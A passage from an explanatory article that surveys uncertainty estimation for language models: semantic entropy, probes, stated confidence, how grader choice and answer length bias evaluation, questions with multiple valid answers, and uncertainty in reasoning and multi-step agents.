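| Semantic entropy | Meanings of ten sampled answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It also worked on longer text. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. The semantic entropy of the new answers identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

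Semantic entropy can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time. If all ten sampled answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero, although the model's regret is very large. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with the random seed.

Tomov and colleagues show that on questions with one right answer, high entropy guarantees high regret, because no answer can then have a probability near 1. In the Australian example, the most probable answer has a probability of 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.51 bits whichever city is right. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low regret, and makes it likely only if the model is seldom both confident and wrong.

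Kuhn and colleagues used semantic entropy instead of mutual information because mutual information takes a lot of compute to estimate for very large models. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that the semantic entropy of a single model is the aleatoric term in the standard entropy formula. It can still predict epistemic error on questions with a single right answer, because the true aleatoric uncertainty about them is zero and any spread in the answers comes from the model. This reasoning fails for questions with several right answers.

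### Cheaper scores

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question. The alternative that needs the least computation is the probability of the answer the model has already given. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35, so the longer answer looks more uncertain. Many researchers take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 for both, but Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification. Both measures still depend on how the answer is worded.

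Stated confidence is easier to obtain, but its quality varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured it with the Brier score, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it used. But the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous Gemini generation. On questions designed to be unknowable, strong models usually stated 25%, the lowest confidence allowed, although their guesses were right much more often than that. A test that checked only for low confidence on unknowable questions would have missed this underconfidence.

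*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked models to judge whether a text was faithful to its source. The judgements of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of their predecessors. Such consistency is weaker than calibration, since a model can be consistently confident in wrong judgements.

To build a probe, researchers record the model's internal activations for many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. A probe could in principle detect a falsehood that the model always repeats, because its training labels mark such answers as wrong. But in the *Nature* study, embedding regression, a probe of this kind, got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. *Uncertainty Quantification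 for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another kind of probe that learns to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. This takes much less compute than calculating semantic entropy directly, but even a perfect probe of this kind would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

### Unreliable grading

A test based on correct answers depends on accurate grading. CIFAR-10 labels can be compared exactly, but a person or program has to judge whether a sentence matches a reference answer. Many studies use ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures. If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets the full score of 1. In "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches, so the precision is 1/6 and the recall is 1. The F1 score, the usual way to combine the two, is 0.29. With a common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong.

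The longer answer also has a lower total probability, so a score based on that probability indicates more uncertainty. The evaluation then counts this as a detected mistake, although the model didn't make one.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that biases shared by the grader and the uncertainty method distort AUROC, whereas unrelated grading errors only add noise. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and a grader reverses 10% of its labels at random. A method with an AUROC of 0.80 then scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66, so their order stays the same. If the grader's errors instead depend on answer length, a method that also depends on length can score higher than a better one.

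They then compared eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when the grader measured word overlap or textual similarity, but it came last when another language model graded the answers. Human labels for 450 answers agreed best with the language model graders, so the success of answer length was mostly an artefact of grading.

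*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much a change of grader can affect a ranking. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches:

| Method | Graded by ROUGE | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

EigenScore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal activations are, and perplexity is based on the average token probability. Under the better grader, semantic entropy moves from last of the four methods to first. Scores don't always fall with this grader. On trivia questions with a Llama model, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The *Nature* study had already used a language model to grade its sentence-length answers, so these objections to ROUGE don't undermine its main result.

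*The Illusion of Progress* also found that the mean and spread of answer lengths could rival semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with the tests by Santilli and colleagues, in which answer length came last. But the spread of lengths across several samples may partly reflect disagreement between them, which the length of a single answer can't reflect.

Language model graders also have faults. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty estimates, its errors in the two roles may be correlated. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of a single grader could add a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to an AUROC, which is as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four graders roughly halved this standard deviation. Researchers could also pick a grader that favours their method. A score based on the least probable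 token in an answer was among the top three methods in 12.5% of tests when Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over graders, but in 50% when they picked the grader that favoured it most.

Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests and writing tasks with rules such as a required word count. Simple scores often did as well as elaborate ones. As with images, no method was best on every task.

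### Questions with several right answers

"Name one essential component of the fire triangle" has three right answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. Tomov and colleagues searched Wikipedia for statements of each fact and used the frequencies, 35%, 36% and 29%, as the true answer distribution. Two imaginary models show what this does to semantic entropy:

| Model's probabilities for heat, fuel and oxygen | Semantic entropy | Regret |
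|---|---|---|
| 35%, 36%, 29% | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.16 bits | 2.75 bits |

The first model matches the reference exactly, but its semantic entropy is higher than that of the model that was uncertain about Australia's capital. The second model has almost no semantic entropy but a large regret.

Tomov and colleagues built reference distributions for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They tested six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and measured how often each method gave the higher score to the question with the higher regret. The table shows the range of this proportion across models; chance is 0.5.

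| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information did worst on MAQA, although it is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues explain this with an ensemble in which each member is certain of a different answer. Mutual information is then at its maximum, but if the answers are equally common, the average prediction is exactly right and the regret is zero. By itself, this example isn't a strong objection, because the members' errors cancel only by luck. The near-chance results over hundreds of questions are a more serious objection. But the ensemble tested was three separately developed models, which are a crude substitute for a posterior, so the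 failure may come from that ensemble rather than from mutual information.

The reference distribution is also debatable. A model that always answers "heat" is always correct, and nothing suggests that it is ignorant of the other two answers. Its regret is large because its answers are required to match their frequency in Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues checked that other text collections gave similar frequencies, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. The results are therefore good evidence that semantic entropy stops tracking regret when several answers are right, but weaker evidence that it stops tracking ignorance.

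The original *MAQA* (2024) paper had also found, with ordinary grading, that AUROCs for detecting errors fell on questions with several answers. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (July 2026) still criticised semantic entropy for wrongly counting a variety of valid answers as uncertainty.

### Isolating the epistemic part

Sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, but not why. Three approaches are meant to identify the cause by changing the prompt or consulting another model.

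Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed *iterative prompting*, which puts a possible answer in the prompt and asks the question again. This is similar in principle to *Experts Don't Cheat*, which trains models to predict pairs of answers. If a model has learned that heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, putting "heat" in the prompt shouldn't change its next answer much. If it hasn't learned the answer, it may repeat whatever the prompt suggests. Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading prompts. A model might copy a false answer even when it would otherwise have answered correctly. In their tests, the method scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA. It scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA, about the same as semantic entropy, even though Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed it for questions with several answers.

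Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, instead change the question. They have a language model write several clarifications $C$ of an input $x$, then compare the answers $Y$ to the clarified versions:

$$H[Y \mid x] = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{disagreement between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H[Y \mid x, C]\big]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}$$

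This is the usual entropy formula with clarifications in place of models, and the roles of the two terms are reversed. Disagreement across clarifications measures aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from the ambiguity of the question. For example, the country in "Who is the president of this country?" might be France or the United States with equal probability. A model that gives one name with certainty for each country has 1 bit of total uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. If it instead splits its probability evenly between two names for each country, the total is 2 bits, and the extra bit is epistemic.

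Hou and colleagues turned to this method after trying a more conventional ensemble, in which they gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate was barely higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. But clarification can't remove the three answers to the fire triangle question, which isn't missing any detail, so the formula would count all 1.58 bits as epistemic. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the second term is an epistemic estimate only if ambiguous inputs are the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that it departs from the traditional definition. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) revisits the problem using interpretations of the question instead of answers to it.

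The third approach uses a larger model as a reference. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a small and a large model on the same text and looked at tokens on which the small model was uncertain. They labelled this uncertainty epistemic if the large model was confident and aleatoric if the large model was also uncertain. For instance, a model with enough knowledge should be confident of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in", while many words could follow "Vänern is".

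Ahdritz and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the AUROC was above 0.9 on Wikipedia text. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. They trained separate probes on tokens for which the small model's entropy was nearly the same, so that the probes couldn't succeed just by using that entropy. They also used Wikipedia articles written after the models were trained, since a large model could otherwise be confident because it had memorised the text. However, the main task was easier than a practical one because it left out tokens on which the large model's entropy was between the two extremes.

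This is one of the few tests for language models with a separate label for epistemic uncertainty, but the label is imperfect. If neither model has learned an obscure fact, their uncertainty about it is labeled aleatoric, and if the large model is confidently wrong, its mistake is used as the reference. The method also can't test the most capable model available, because there is no larger model to compare it with.

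Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more information can reduce, so a more direct test would add information and check whether the estimate falls. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they would answer correctly, and Ahdritz and colleagues report that the predicted confidence tended to rise when the prompt included relevant hints. A good version would also include irrelevant and false hints, since an uncertainty estimate that falls after any hint is responding to the presence of a hint rather than its content. Unlike tests that need a larger reference model, this one would work on the strongest models.

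### Newer models and agents

Most tests of these methods still use small models. *SENECA* (May 2026) compared semantic entropy with competing methods on open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC of 0.790 in the *Nature* study is therefore best read as a result for 2023 models rather than an estimate for current ones. Whatever the model, any method that measures only variation between samples will miss a falsehood repeated in every sample. Length bias also remains a risk for new models if the grader is sensitive to length. Results on stated confidence have become outdated faster, as the two 2026 comparisons show.

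When a model reasons at length before answering, uncertainty can be measured in its reasoning as well as its answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the entropy of token predictions rose sharply where a chain of reasoning first went wrong, and stayed higher in the faulty steps that followed. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) criticises semantic entropy over final answers for discarding the reasoning behind each answer. Ten chains of reasoning that all end in "yes" have zero semantic entropy, even if they give incompatible reasons.

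Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as web search, are harder to evaluate. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, errors are independent, and none can be repaired. It will complete only 37% of 100-step tasks, although its uncertainty is low at every step. Real agents can recover from errors, so high uncertainty at one step doesn't mean the task will fail.

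Two studies from August 2026 found that existing scores work poorly in this setting. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that neither token probabilities nor stated confidence was enough to identify failed runs, and that signs of failure were spread across the connections between steps. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured how well three families of uncertainty scores predicted failure at each stage of long research tasks, and found that scores from the middle of a task were of limited use. This may be because the agents often abandoned one line of search for another, and uncertainty about an abandoned search has little bearing on the final answer. A score could therefore do well when tested at the end of a task but still be useless for stopping a failing run early, when stopping would save the most money.

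Interaction also changes which uncertainty is reducible. If a user asks "Who is the president of this country?", an agent can ask which country they mean, but a model that must answer immediately can't remove the ambiguity. Tomov and colleagues make this point about under-specified questions, citing Hou and colleagues and Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), and reserve "aleatoric" for ambiguity that no clarification would resolve.

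An agent may benefit more from estimating which action would reduce its uncertainty than from dividing that uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Researchers could test such estimates by pausing a task and continuing it separately from that point with a reply from the user, a relevant document, more time to reason, or no help. If the estimated cause is a missing fact, the document should help more than the user's reply. Unlike checking whether the final answer is right, this would test the estimated cause of the uncertainty as well as the estimated amount.
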